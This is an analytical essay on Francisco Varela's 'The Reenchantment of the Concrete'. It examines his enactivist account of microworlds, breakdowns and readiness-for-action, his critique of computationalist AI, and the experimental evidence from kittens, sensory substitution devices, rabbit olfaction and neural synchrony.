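# Francisco Varela's "The Reenchantment of the Concrete": microworlds, breakdowns and readiness-for-action

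## The essay and the view of mind it opposed

"The Reenchantment of the Concrete" is a 1992 essay by the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela (1946–2001) about what knowledge is made of. Varela argued that people and animals know the world first through practised ways of handling particular situations, such as sitting down to lunch with a friend, and that general rules and abstract reasoning come later and rest on those skills. He concluded that everyday competence, though it looks simple, is the difficult part of studying minds and designing machines.

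Varela took his doctorate at Harvard in 1970 with a thesis on insect eyes. He became known in the following decade for the theory of autopoiesis, developed with Humberto Maturana, which defines a living thing as a system that keeps producing itself. Observer Web's *Francisco J. Varela*, an archive of his career, lists him as a director of research at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, from 1988 until his death. The year before the essay appeared, he published *The Embodied Mind* with the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch.

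### The versions of the text

Jonathan Crary and Sanford Kwinter published Varela's essay in *Incorporations* (1992), volume six of the Zone series. The book is a heavily illustrated, non-scientific anthology of 648 pages about the breakdown of the boundary between organisms and machines. The novelist J. G. Ballard contributed a glossary of the twentieth century, and Varela's essay comes right after a piece by the philosopher Gilbert Simondon on the genesis of the individual.

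Readers in that setting took the essay as philosophy. Linda Brigham (1996), reviewing the volume in *Academia, Inc*, discussed Varela in only part of a sentence. She grouped him with two other contributors on perception, Leif Finkel and François Dagognet, as writers who undermine the ordinary distinction between subject and object by a "reverse idealism", in which objects owe their character to the makeup of the body rather than, as Kant held, to categories of the mind. This fairly describes one strand of the essay but leaves out the claim about skill, which makes up most of the argument.

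Varela reused this material. The Observer Web bibliography, adapted from his own list, describes the *Incorporations* essay as a reprint of "Brain Time, Cognitive Time", a paper from a 1991 volume of the Piaget Symposium. In 1995 the title reappeared, hyphenated as "The Re-Enchantment of the Concrete", on the opening chapter of Steels and Brooks's *The Artificial Life Route to Artificial Intelligence*. That book grew out of a conference where biologists and AI researchers asked whether a new approach to artificial intelligence was forming. By then Varela had a stake in the answer because, as the literary scholar Katherine Hayles recounts, he had moved after *The Embodied Mind* into artificial life, the study of living processes through artificial systems, and had co-edited the papers of its first European conference.

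The third version is a set of lectures on ethics that Varela gave in Bologna, published in Italian in 1992 and in English as *Ethical Know-How* in 1999. Varela wanted to show that good conduct is mostly a skill and only occasionally a matter of judgement. He needed an account of skill to do this, so the first lecture covers the same material as the essay. Long stretches of it match the 1995 chapter almost sentence for sentence.

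The quotations below come from the 1995 chapter, which Varela wrote in English. The first lecture goes further at several points, notably on what computationalism is and how concepts grow out of bodily skill. Those points are paraphrased from the Spanish edition, Varela's *Etica y Acción*. What follows therefore does not reproduce the exact wording of 1992.

### Computationalism

Computationalism is the view that thinking is manipulating symbols according to logic-like rules. Varela treats it as the working assumption of AI research from 1950 to 1980 and considers the digital computer its fullest expression.

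Suppose a program has to make a robot carry a cup from a table to a sink. The program holds a description of the room as a list of statements: the robot is at the door, the cup is on the table, the robot's hand is empty. It also holds a list of actions, each with its conditions and effects. "Grasp the cup" requires that the robot be at the table with an empty hand, and afterwards the cup is in the hand and no longer on the table. The program searches by trying out actions on the description until it finds a sequence that ends with the cup in the sink: drive to the table, grasp, drive to the sink, release. The robot doesn't move until the program has found the whole sequence.

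Almost everything we would call intelligent in this design happens in the search. The camera supplies statements and the motors carry out the result. The design has real advantages, since the same search works in any room that someone can describe in the right form, and an engineer can check the plan before the robot carries it out. But a programmer had to decide beforehand that the room consists of a door, a table, a cup and a sink, and that the position of the cup matters while the wet patch on the floor does not. Varela's criticism starts with this prior decision. He writes in his 1995 chapter that computationalists treat perception as the problem of "recovering predetermined properties of the world". On their view, the world is already divided into the relevant pieces before the perceiver has done anything in it.

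Varela took much of this from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of early AI. In *An Adventure in Ethics*, Gallagher (2024), who knew Varela in his last years, traces both Varela's attack on computationalism and his interest in expertise to Dreyfus. Dreyfus held that beginners follow rules and that experts, after enough practice, mostly stop following them and see what the situation requires. Varela turned this against computational cognitive science, which he said in Bologna had mainly studied the behaviour of beginners.

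Varela also thought the brain was the wrong kind of organ for the job. The 1995 chapter describes brains as patchworks of subnetworks assembled by a long history of tinkering, each good at some restricted task. Varela took a model of mind along these lines from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In Minsky's "society" of mind, many small agents each handle a small-scale problem, and they combine into larger agencies. Minsky saw an advantage in keeping some of the agencies separate, because the more widely each operation spreads over one large network, the harder it is to run many at once without interference.

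Varela accepted that the mind is disunified, but objected that Minsky's agents are abstract functions with no link to sensing and moving. Disunity alone doesn't rule out computationalism because, as Varela acknowledges, Minsky's society can include agencies that manipulate symbols in the classical way. The argument against computationalism therefore has to rest on the body's role in cognition.

### Enaction

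Varela calls his alternative enaction, the view that an organism brings forth the world it knows through its own bodily activity. In the 1995 chapter, he reduces this view to two theses. The first is that perception consists in perceptually guided action, and the second is that cognitive structures emerge from the recurrent sensorimotor patterns that make this guidance possible.

The thesis about perception sounds circular because the word appears on both sides, and this is intentional. Someone who reaches for a cup leans forward, which makes the cup look larger and shift against the background. That change guides the hand, and the movement of the hand and head changes the view again. In this loop, which Varela calls sensorimotor coupling, movement changes what the person senses, and sensing guides the movement. The camera finished its part before the search began, but here perception continues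 throughout the action. On Varela's account, perceiving the cup *is* successfully keeping this loop going.

A computationalist asks how the brain reconstructs a cup from the image on the retina, while Varela asks what regular links between sensing and moving let a particular body's hand reach it. These links differ from body to body. A fly has other senses and other ways of moving, and to the fly the cup's rim is a place to land. Varela also places an individual's sensorimotor capacities in a wider biological and cultural setting. His main evidence for this view is an experiment on kittens that could see but could not steer their own movement.

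Varela denied that the perceiver makes the world up. He held that reality depends on the perceiver, though not on whim, because what counts as the *relevant* world is inseparable from the perceiver's structure. Self-described enactivists still disagree about how far this dependence goes. The philosopher Alva Noë holds that we enact presence, the fact that the world shows up for us at all. Varela's former co-author Thompson (2025) disagrees, holding in *Enaction as the Bringing Forth of Worlds* that we bring forth a world itself, and not only our experience of it. The testable part of Varela's case needs only the modest claim that an animal's body and movements determine which features of its surroundings it can pick up and use.

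The thesis about cognitive structures is more ambitious, because a critic can grant everything so far and answer that it concerns "low" functions like reaching and walking. Varela saw the objection coming. His reply begins with the psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how infants shape their world through what they do with their bodies, and who found the roots of even advanced thinking there. It continues with the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. On their account meaningful concepts have two sources: the structure that bodily experience already has, and our capacity to project that structure imaginatively onto other things. (A stock illustration is the way English speakers talk about prices going up, as if money were a pile.)

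Varela uses the example of the category "chair", which falls between the narrower "rocking chair" and the broader "furniture". Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues showed in 1976 that this middle level is psychologically basic. It is the most general level at which a category's members have similar perceived shapes, and also the most general at which people use similar movements to deal with them. People have a way of sitting on chairs, for example, but no single way of handling furniture. Clusters of attributes also stand out most at this level. Varela concludes that a category is basic because of the structure of our bodies and the interactions this allows, not because of how things are arranged in a ready-made world.

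That claim goes further than the findings do. The point about movements supports him directly, but the point about attributes does not clearly do so, since seats, legs and backs tend to occur together whether or not anybody sits down. A computationalist could say that a good learning program would find the same middle level from the statistics of objects. Rosch's work shows that bodily interaction goes along with our most natural concepts, but not how much the body contributes to forming them.

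### The abstract and the concrete

In the 1995 chapter, Varela calls the tradition he opposes "abstract", choosing this plainer word over the usual labels "rationalistic", "Cartesian" and "objectivist". In his view, Western thinking about knowledge tends toward the general and the formal, and toward whatever can be represented and planned ahead, and it treats units of that kind as the natural ones. Varela thinks this is backwards, and writes that the proper units of knowledge are "primarily concrete, embodied, lived".

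A cook who has used the same stove for ten years knows that the left burner runs hot and that the big pan needs a minute longer. Varela says the concrete is "how we arrive and where we stay", rather than a stage on the way to something better. On his view, the cook knows how to cook on this stove, with a body that has done it a few thousand times, and people later extracted the recipe from many such performances. The abstract view he opposed treats the recipe, which any cook could follow in any kitchen, as her real knowledge and the rest as local interference. Varela denies that any such essence lies beneath context and history, which he says are "not a noise that occludes the brighter pattern".

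Varela's Bologna lecture contains a mild claim and a strong one. The mild claim is that deliberation has a limited role, which is to reason things out when people's skills fail them. Few people would dispute this, and Varela says outright that he does not want to deny the importance of analysis. The strong claim is that all knowledge is know-how, and that what we call general or abstract is an aggregate of readinesses to act. This would have to be true even of a proof in number theory, and Varela only outlines an explanation of how it could be, drawing on Lakoff and Johnson.

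### The argument in steps

Varela does not number his steps. Put in order, with the chapter and the lecture combined, they run roughly as follows.

1. Most of what people do in a day they do without deliberating. For each familiar situation they have a readiness-for-action: a posture, a mood and a set of likely actions that belong to it.
2. When the situation changes, the person or animal settles into a new readiness out of its own resources and history. Nothing outside dictates the choice, and no plan fixes it in advance.
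3. The brain is a patchwork of specialised networks that contend and cooperate, with no central reasoner in charge.
4. Perception is action that perception guides, so what an organism perceives depends on how its body links sensing and moving.
5. Concepts and other cognitive structures arise from sensorimotor patterns that recur.
6. The basic skills took evolution a very long time, and deliberate reasoning arrived late and quickly. Programs on the computationalist plan failed at simple tasks that even small insects manage.

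Varela concludes that the units of knowledge are concrete and that abstract knowledge builds on them. The hard problem for cognitive science and AI is therefore common sense, by which he means the ability to settle on a fitting stance when a situation changes.

A computationalist can consistently accept the description of daily life in (1). Varela calls skilled activity transparent, meaning that it runs without deliberation or notice, but this describes how the activity seems to the person doing it. The cook's brain may still be applying rules she never notices. To rule that out, Varela needs the claims about the brain and perception in (3) and (4), which are matters for experiment.

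The claim that concepts arise from sensorimotor patterns (5) also does not imply that abstract knowledge consists of them. Children often learn to count on their fingers, but it does not follow that an accountant's arithmetic is made of finger movements. Varela grants that bodily experience makes concepts possible and constrains them without strictly determining them, so mature reasoning might well follow rules of its own.

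The conclusion about common sense depends most on (6). The fact that people do something constantly and without effort does not show that it is difficult to explain or build. Breathing is also constant and effortless, and engineers built ventilators long ago. To show that common sense is hard, Varela needs the long evolutionary history and the failures of the early programs. The evolutionary history is suggestive at best, because the time evolution took to produce a skill is a poor measure of the time an engineer will need. The failures show only what machines could not do by about 1990, and later machines could succeed.

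## Microworlds and breakdowns in everyday life

In his first Bologna lecture, Varela describes walking down a street at the end of the day, on his way to meet someone and with nothing much on his mind. He reaches into his pocket and finds that his wallet isn't in its usual place. He stops, confused, and his mood changes. Before he has taken this in, a different world has formed. He sees clearly that he left the wallet in the shop where he just bought cigarettes, he worries about his money and papers, and he wants to hurry back. He now hardly notices the trees and the passers-by.

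Varela thinks ordinary life consists of episodes like this, most of them much less noticeable.

### The wallet, step by step

A microidentity is who a person is in one kind of situation, understood as a readiness-for-action that includes a posture, a mood and likely actions. A microworld is the situation as it appears to someone with that readiness. Varela pairs the two because he thinks how we present ourselves can't be separated from how things and other people appear to us.

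During the walk, Varela's readiness-for-action consists of a relaxed body, an easy pace and no urge to do anything in particular. His microidentity is that of a man out for a stroll, and his microworld is a street with trees and people he can look at or not. He relies on his wallet without thinking about it, as he does on the pavement.

The breakdown occurs when the stroller finds the pocket empty. The stroller's readiness-for-action no longer fits the situation, and for a moment nothing replaces it. Varela doesn't describe this moment as a separate microworld, and reports only the halt, the confusion and the change of feeling.

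Once he realises he has lost something, he is worried and ready to turn round and walk fast. His microworld now consists of the shop, the way back and the time it will take to get there. It no longer includes the trees or, presumably, the person he was going to meet.

In *Patterns of Life*, Varela (1997) distinguishes an organism's environment, its surroundings as an outside observer would describe them, from its world, those surroundings as they matter to the organism. Sucrose is a chemical in a bacterium's environment, but it is food only in the bacterium's world. Varela adds that an organism has to value whatever it meets, and that ignoring something is one way of valuing it. The street has not changed, so the trees are still in the hurrying man's environment, and he deals with them by ignoring them.

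"World" may be too strong a word for what changed. On its own, the wallet story shows a change only in the man's experience, in who he is and in his situation. That is less than the world Thompson thinks enaction brings forth.

### Transparency

Most changes of microworld are harder to notice. At lunch we handle the cutlery, hold ourselves in a certain way and time the pauses in the conversation, all without deliberating. Varela calls the self that is having lunch transparent. When we go back to the office, we shift to a different readiness, with a different way of talking, posture and judgements about what matters. Although nothing has gone wrong, Varela counts this change as a small breakdown, at the opposite end of the scale from sudden danger.

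Varela credits the idea of transparency to Fernando Flores, a Chilean engineer and former government minister, who had developed it at length with M. Graves in an unpublished manuscript that Varela read. The idea draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, and Gallagher calls readiness for action a Heideggerian notion. Heidegger's usual example is a hammer. While a carpenter attends to the job, the hammer is ready-to-hand, meaning available for use and hardly noticed as an object. If the head comes loose, or the hammer isn't on its hook, the carpenter has to stop and think about it. Varela's wallet is ready-to-hand in the same way until he misses it. Heidegger used such interruptions mainly to bring out what had been in the background, whereas Varela wanted to know how the next readiness for action forms.

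### Where microworlds come from

Someone who has just arrived in a foreign country has few ready-made microworlds. The visitor has to deliberate over simple acts, such as eating or making conversation, or learn them from scratch. Varela concludes that people acquire microworlds by living in them over time. Reading about a place is a poor substitute, because a visitor may know that people there eat only with the right hand and still have to think about it at every mouthful.

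Varela describes competence as largely a set of recurring transitions between microworlds. On this view, the visitor also lacks the practised sense of when the meal is over, or when the joking stops and business begins.

Much of this history is shared. In the English text that Gallagher quotes, Varela says our ways of behaving "become transparent to us as we grow up in society". The history can also be short. In *Patterns of Life*, Varela says that people who try virtual reality feel at home in a new body after about fifteen minutes, even with poor images. This example understates the history involved, since they already have decades of practice at looking and moving. "History" can therefore mean anything from fifteen minutes to an upbringing, and Varela doesn't say how much of it a given microworld needs.

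### Why breakdowns carry the argument

Varela thinks that once a microworld is in place, its workings can be analyzed. A researcher can ask how people at lunch handle a fork and what the best way to do so would be. It is harder to explain why this microworld formed and not another. To explain this, Varela relies on his claim that the agent finds its next stance from its own resources and history, without an outside decision or earlier plan. He traces the autonomy and creativity of living things to this common-sense ability.

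Varela's simplest case is the cockroach, which can stop, walk slowly, walk fast or run, and has few other ways of moving. With this small repertoire it copes in practically any surroundings, natural or artificial. A biologist can study how it runs, but Varela asks how it comes to treat one situation as calling for a run and another for a slow walk.

In *Patterns of Life* Varela writes that agents continually work out their next move afresh rather than taking it ready-made from "a repertoire of potential alternatives". He compares this to jazz improvisation, in which the surroundings provide only the "excuse" for the music. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the cockroach, which does have a repertoire of alternatives, or with his statement in Bologna that each situation activates several alternative microworlds. He is more consistent if we take him to mean that agents choose afresh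 among alternatives that already exist.

Even this claim is too strong for some of Varela's own examples. People go back to the office when the lunch hour ends because their working hours were set long before. Varela could fairly answer that the timetable fixes only where they go, not their tone of voice or their first remark to a colleague. But he would then be conceding that plans partly determine what people do.

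A cockroach following a fixed rule like "run from a sudden draught" would pick a fitting gait much of the time. Evolution would have built the rule into the animal, so it would meet Varela's condition that the stance come from the animal's own resources and history. His argument at this point excludes an outside controller, but not built-in rules.

By 1997 Varela had extended the idea of breakdown to the single cell. A drop in a chemical the cell needs is a minor breakdown, and a tear in its membrane is a major one. Each triggers an action to restore what has been lost, and he sums up cognition in general as "action about what is missing". The missing wallet is a literal example. A cell that fails to mend its membrane dies, so there is a clear sense in which the repair succeeds or fails. But survival seldom decides which stance is fitting for someone returning to the office after lunch. That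 depends on the standards of the office, which come from other people.

### Know-how, know-what and the beginner

Varela's lecture opens with examples of ethical conduct. He hears a crash in the street and immediately goes to help. He arrives at the office, senses that a secretary is upset, and changes the subject with a joke. These acts show know-how, or practised skill. At other times he reads about the war in Yugoslavia and calls a friend to contribute to a relief campaign, or worries about his son and resolves to be more involved in his schoolwork. In these cases he could explain his reasons, and he feels that the act is his own. They show know-what, which is knowledge he can state and reason with.

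Varela says that he borrowed the distinction from the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) that by habit we "do a thousand useful acts without thinking of them". Gallagher reports that Varela had not read much Dewey and took the passage from Dreyfus, who had quoted it some years earlier. The passage gives only limited support to Varela's strong claim that all knowledge is know-how. Dewey allows that we may call such habits knowledge if we choose, but then says that knowledge of facts and knowledge that involves reflection are of a different sort.

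Varela also acknowledges Dreyfus's account of skill as a major influence, alongside his own work on sensing and moving and his experience of Buddhist practice. Dreyfus describes how a rule-following novice becomes an intuitive expert, and Varela adds that breakdowns can reverse this process. When a breakdown leaves us no longer expert in our microworld, we deliberate and analyse, like beginners trying to get comfortable with a task. Know-what therefore has its role in breakdowns. On this basis, Varela criticises computational cognitive science, with its rules, for having mostly studied beginners.

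Varela's own main example does not fit very well with the idea that deliberation begins at breakdowns. The missing wallet is a breakdown, but he does not deliberate, because he remembers where he last had it as soon as he starts to worry. It would be more accurate to say that deliberation begins when no familiar microworld follows the breakdown, as happens to the visitor abroad.

Experts still draw on their expertise when they run into difficulty. A chess master in an unfamiliar position has to calculate, but does so with a large stock of remembered patterns and a good sense of which moves are worth considering. If experts also deliberate, and do it better than novices, then a science of deliberation applies to experts as well as beginners.

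### Do experts think while they act?

Gallagher raised a related objection in his 2024 lecture, starting from Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Dreyfus modelled his ethical expert on one part of it, the ability to see the right thing to do and do it, in a flow that Dreyfus was willing to call mindless. Aristotle also expected the wise person to deliberate well, but Dreyfus left this out because he thought reflection gets in the way of skilled performance.

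Gallagher also complains that Dreyfus never properly explains how people learn skills from one another, and that he confuses practical wisdom with mere cleverness, which a criminal may have. He recalls that when they sat on a panel together in Oslo, before an audience of Olympic coaches, Dreyfus seemed not to recognise the difference.

He thinks Varela did better, because Varela's expert is mindful. Varela drew here on Mencius, a Confucian thinker of about the fourth century BC. Mindful people attend to the situation and to their own inclinations, extend a response from a familiar case to a similar one, and stay alert instead of reacting automatically. This partly answers the objection that experts think while they act. They do think, if thinking means paying attention and noticing resemblances, and they can do both without stopping to weigh their options.

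Some tasks, however, require weighing options. Varela accepted that every society needs rules. Gallagher points out that someone has to draw them up, that this seems to take reflection and discussion, and that Varela doesn't explain how it would happen. Gallagher proposes treating deliberation as a form of know-how too. People can be good or bad at knowing when, how and with whom to deliberate, and they often do it in conversation with others.

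The best reply open to Varela is that deliberation is itself a skill, and experience of committee work makes this plausible. But if deliberation is a skill, Varela can no longer contrast it with skill, and he has no reason to expect it only in breakdowns. A computationalist can also agree that people reason skilfully and still ask whether the skill consists in manipulating symbols.

### Counting microworlds

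The number of microworlds in the wallet story depends on how we count them. There are two if we go by what Varela is trying to do, and perhaps three if we go by his mood. Lunch could be one microworld or several dozen, since cutting bread, telling a story and catching the waiter's eye each have their own posture and likely next moves. Varela says we could pick out the typical microworlds of a normal day, but that he wants us to recognise that they recur, not to catalogue them.

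Later writers have used the terms on very different scales. *The ethics of sense-making* discusses activism and describes a "micro-world" of boycotting multinational products that can last for weeks. *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind* presents Varela's microidentities as short-lived groups of neurons that fire in step. *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* takes up the idea of an agent as a bundle of microidentities and connects the nervous system with stable, recurring patterns of sensing and moving.

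Varela's own usage doesn't settle the matter. Cuffari, Fourlas and Whatley (2022), in *Bringing new life in*, quote a passage from *Ethical Know-How* that mentions "constant shifts in forms of attention typical of our microidentities". This suggests attention as a test, but attention shifts many times during a single lunch. In *The Emergent Self*, Varela (2001) said "I don't have one identity, I have a bricolage of various identities", but he listed cellular, immune and cognitive identities. These belong to systems of the body, and a person has them all at once, whatever the situation.

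This is a problem for the claim that microworlds are the *units* of knowledge, because we need some way to tell where one unit ends and the next begins. It matters less for the claim about transitions, since we can agree that a strolling man has become a hurrying man without agreeing on how many microworlds he has passed through. But an experimenter needs something to measure. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, who admired Varela, remarked in the same volume that experimental colleagues presented with his style of theory "wouldn't see what the next experiment is". The groups of neurons are the most promising thing to measure, because a recording could in principle show when one forms and dissolves.

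### What a first-person description can establish

Varela tells the wallet story from the point of view of the person experiencing it, and he doesn't say whether it actually happened. This is weak evidence by a standard he later set himself. In the conversation published as *Three Gestures of Becoming Aware* (Varela and Scharmer, 2000), Scharmer reminds Varela that he once said the twentieth-century cognitive sciences had a blind spot: they lacked a proper method of gaining access to experience, and wrongly supposed that they knew a lot about it.

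Even a better method would leave a gap here. Varela reports that the new world was there before he noticed it, so he did not observe what produced it. His brain may have quickly searched its memory for the last place he used the wallet, which would be classical computation. Or networks shaped by long practice may have settled into a new pattern. Either process could feel like suddenly knowing. Varela explains why so few people had paid attention to everyday skill by remarking that we do not see that we do not see, and the remark applies equally to someone who reports that no reasoning took place.

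A theorist can use the description to see how much there is to explain. When Varela notices that his wallet is missing, his posture, mood, pace and attention all change together within moments, along with his belief about where it is. A program that only corrected its entry for the wallet's location would leave out most of that. There is no such description for the cockroach, so all the evidence has to come from watching the animal and recording from its nerves.

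## Experiments on perception and brain activity

In 1963 the American psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on kittens that became the standard evidence for the first thesis of enaction, that perception is perceptually guided action. Varela's description of it in his first Bologna lecture is more dramatic than the result.

### Walking kittens and carried kittens

Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens. They kept eight pairs in the dark until the animals were big enough to work the apparatus, and gave the other two pairs some earlier experience of light while holding them still. For three hours a day, they put each pair into a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around a central post in a harness. The other sat in a small box on the opposite arm, and a mechanical linkage moved the box as the first kitten walked. The kitten in the box could move its head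 and legs, but its steps did not move the box. Both kittens therefore saw much the same stripes, but only the first could change the view by walking.

The experimenters then lowered each kitten towards a surface to see whether it stretched out its paws in time, and moved an object towards its face to see whether it blinked. They also set it on a narrow bridge with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep drop, covered with glass, on the other. The walkers passed all three tests, while the passengers failed them and stepped off either side of the bridge about equally often. After two days of running free in a lit room, the passengers passed the paw and bridge tests.

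Varela says in the lecture that the carried kittens behaved as if they were blind, bumping into things and losing their balance. The three tests measured neither collisions nor balance. The carried kittens' pupils reacted normally to light, and they could follow a moving object with their eyes, which a blind animal cannot do. But they could not use sight to guide their paws and steps. This narrower result fits Varela's thesis quite well, but it gives less support to his further claim that we do not see objects by extracting their visual features, because the kittens could still pick out a moving object. He could answer that their heads and eyes were free, so they had practised only that skill.

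The lecture's footnote cites the wrong paper, a 1958 study in which Held and Hein had adults look at their own hands through a prism that shifted everything sideways. People who moved their hands themselves learned to correct for the shift, while those whose hands the experimenter moved did not. Varela later retold the kitten experiment in *El fenómeno de la vida*, where he described just two kittens, blind at birth.

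The carried kittens may simply have become timid or inattentive. Hein and colleagues tested this in 1970 by letting each kitten walk with one eye open and ride with the other. The same animal then passed the tests with its walking eye and failed with its riding eye, which general timidity can't explain. Attention is harder to rule out. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues gave carried kittens toy cars to watch, and these kittens learned to avoid the deep side. But they also turned their heads a lot to follow the cars, so it is unclear whether attention or movement made the difference. Several laboratories found that people could adapt to prisms without moving themselves. Self-movement clearly helps animals and people learn to use their eyes, but the evidence that they always need it is weaker.

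### Seeing with the skin

Varela anticipated the objection that findings in kittens might not apply to people, so he turned to the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita, who built a device that let blind people feel camera images on their skin. The lecture dates Bach-y-Rita's book to 1962, but it came out in 1972, and his team first reported the device in *Nature* in 1969.

The team mounted 400 small vibrators, in a grid of twenty by twenty, in the back of an old dentist's chair. A television camera stood beside it on a tripod, and bright areas of the image made the matching vibrators buzz. Six blind people trained on it, sweeping the camera over objects themselves. They began by telling vertical lines from slanting ones, went on to simple shapes, and eventually recognised 25 everyday objects, such as a telephone and a cup. With practice, they stopped noticing a buzzing on their backs and reported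 objects in front of them. When someone else held the camera, they felt only patterns on the skin. Bach-y-Rita also described a user who threw up his arms and leaned back when somebody zoomed the lens without warning, as if something were coming at his face, although the image had grown on his back.

This is good evidence that people can learn to perceive things at a distance through a new channel, and that controlling the sensor helps. But control alone may not be enough. In 1986 William Epstein and colleagues, including Bach-y-Rita, gave sighted volunteers a similar device without telling them what it was for. The volunteers noticed that the vibrations depended on their movements, but they generally did not conclude that there was an object out there. Bach-y-Rita's trainees, by contrast, knew from the start that a camera was pointing at something.

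The result also falls well short of ordinary sight. A later version of the device delivers the picture through electrodes on the tongue. In 2001, users with 144 electrodes reached a sharpness of about 20/430 after nine hours of practice, far worse than the usual threshold for legal blindness. Bach-y-Rita reported that some users were disappointed when they "saw" a loved one's face, because it stirred no feeling. In 2006, Ron Kupers and colleagues stimulated the visual cortex of trained blind users with magnetic pulses, and some of the users felt tingling on the tongue. Those users had recruited visual cortex for the task but still experienced touch. Some psychologists now compare using these devices to reading, in which people also learn about distant things through practised attention to marks.

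### From perception to concepts

The evidence so far concerns seeing and moving. To extend his argument to concepts, Varela relies on a 1976 study in which Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues examined basic-level categories such as "chair".

To measure how similar objects were in shape, the team laid their outlines over one another and calculated the overlap. For movements, they asked students to write down, in as much detail as they could, what their muscles do when they use or handle each object. They did not record the movements themselves. Similarity of movement, the criterion Varela's argument needs most, therefore rests on what people say about their bodies, and people who already have the concept "chair" will naturally think of sitting.

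The students treated "fish" and "tree" as the basic categories for animals and plants, not "trout" and "maple" as the team had expected. Perhaps they had little contact with fish or trees. In 1991 James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor found that dog and bird experts could sort animals by breed or species as quickly as by the broader names. Practice can therefore shift the level at which people most easily sort things, which fits Varela's emphasis on history. But birdwatchers seldom handle birds, so the practice need not involve the kind of bodily interaction he has in mind.

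Varela follows Lakoff and Johnson in explaining abstract thought through bodily patterns. They find the pattern of a container in talk of being in trouble, and that of a path in talk of getting somewhere with an argument. On this account, we reason by applying general operations to these patterns, such as focusing, scanning, and switching figure and ground.

Most of Lakoff and Johnson's evidence comes from language, which may show only how people talk. In 2002, Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak offered a more direct test. They found that people judged a sentence about something moving towards them faster if they had to pull their hand towards themselves to answer, even when the thing moving was abstract, such as a story. The result became one of the best known in the field, but 18 laboratories later repeated the experiment together and reported in 2022 that they had found no such effect.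 One failed prediction need not refute a theory, but the step from perception to concepts is now the weakest in Varela's argument.

### What rabbits' brains do when they sniff

Varela also needs to explain how the brain moves from one readiness-for-action to the next. He takes his explanation from the neurophysiologist Walter Freeman, who recorded activity in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that receives signals from the nose. *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world* (Skarda and Freeman, 1987) describes the results and draws philosophical conclusions from them.

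Freeman's group implanted a grid of 64 electrodes on the left olfactory bulb of each of five rabbits, covering about a fifth of the bulb's surface. The thirsty rabbits learned to lick in response to a smell that was followed two seconds later by water. They only sniffed in response to another smell that was not followed by water.

Between sniffs, the electrical activity in the olfactory bulb was low and irregular. When a motivated rabbit breathed in, the bulb produced a burst of regular oscillation, which collapsed as the animal breathed out. All 64 electrodes picked up the same waveform during a burst, but it was stronger in some places than in others. The researchers could identify which smell the rabbit had met only from this pattern of strong and weak spots. They did so far above chance in four of the five rabbits. The exception was a rabbit that had also failed to tell the smells apart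 in its behaviour.

The maps stayed the same from session to session as long as the training did. New maps appeared only for rewarded smells. When the experimenters introduced a new rewarded smell, or stopped rewarding an old one, all the maps seemed to shift, but only slightly, at about 7 per cent of the variation between sessions. The activity therefore depended on what a smell had come to mean to a thirsty animal as well as on its chemistry. Varela says only that the rabbit must meet a smell several times, which understates the finding.

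Skarda and Freeman explain this with attractors, which are patterns of activity that a system settles into from many different starting points. In their model, each learned smell has its own attractor. All the attractors become available when the animal breathes in, the smell determines which one the bulb settles into, and they disappear when the animal breathes out. An unfamiliar smell leads to none of them and leaves the bulb in an irregular state that Skarda and Freeman call a deterministic "I don't know". A new attractor can form from this state if a reward follows.

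Skarda and Freeman also held that the irregular activity is chaotic, meaning that it looks random but follows fixed equations. This claim is less well supported than the maps. They relied partly on a statistical estimate of how complex the activity was, and Paul Rapp and colleagues showed in 1993 that filtered noise can look like chaos on such estimates. Skarda and Freeman also pointed out that their model needs connections between cells that nobody had directly demonstrated, and that it covers only the first instant of recognition.

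### How one readiness wins

In his third Bologna lecture, Varela extends this picture to the whole brain. He proposes that every microworld depends on a large group of neurons that are briefly active together. At a breakdown, that group stops dominating, and the situation activates several competing subnetworks. Each involves a different interpretation of the situation, along with expectations, an emotional tone and a readiness to act. The subnetworks exchange signals in fast oscillations for a fraction of a second until one dominates, and its readiness to act determines what the person does next. For the man without his wallet, competing subnetworks might prepare him to search his other pockets or go back to the shop.

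Varela says the winner need not be the best by any measure. The process is more like a ball on a ridge that has to roll down one side or the other. He adds that we can never experience the contest, because we can only live in a microworld once it has formed.

The rabbit recordings support parts of Varela's account, showing that a brain region switches quickly between whole patterns of activity and that past learning determines which patterns it has. But Skarda and Freeman never recorded competition between rival patterns. In their model, the smell determines the attractor, which gives the outside world a larger role than Varela's account suggests. A rabbit also goes through the whole cycle with every sniff, even when the smell is familiar, whereas a microworld such as a stroll or a lunch can last an hour. The closest thing to a breakdown in the data is an unfamiliar smell that matches no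 attractor. Varela also gives the oscillations a period of about 5 to 10 milliseconds, but the range that most interested Skarda and Freeman, 20 to 90 cycles a second, corresponds to periods of 11 to 50 milliseconds.

### Synchrony and readiness in people

Varela spent much of the 1990s looking for such groups of neurons in human beings. In 1999 he, Eugenio Rodriguez and other colleagues published a study of ten people who looked at black-and-white pictures. The pictures looked like faces when upright, but most people saw only blotches when the pictures were upside down. About a quarter of a second after a picture appeared, fast brain rhythms at distant points on the scalp synchronized if the viewer saw a face. They then fell markedly out of sync, and synchronized again around the time the viewer pressed a button to answer. The team suggested that the brain had to break up the group of neurons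 involved in seeing the picture before it could form the group needed to press the button. Varela's account of breakdowns predicts such a gap.

Later work weakened this evidence. In 2005 Logan Trujillo and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the synchrony depended on technical choices, including which electrode served as the reference. In 2008 Shlomit Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues found that tiny eye movements produce much of the fast rhythm that scalp electrodes pick up at about this moment. Recordings from inside the skull do show fast rhythms when people look at such faces, so the activity is real, but the long-distance synchrony measured from the scalp remains in doubt.

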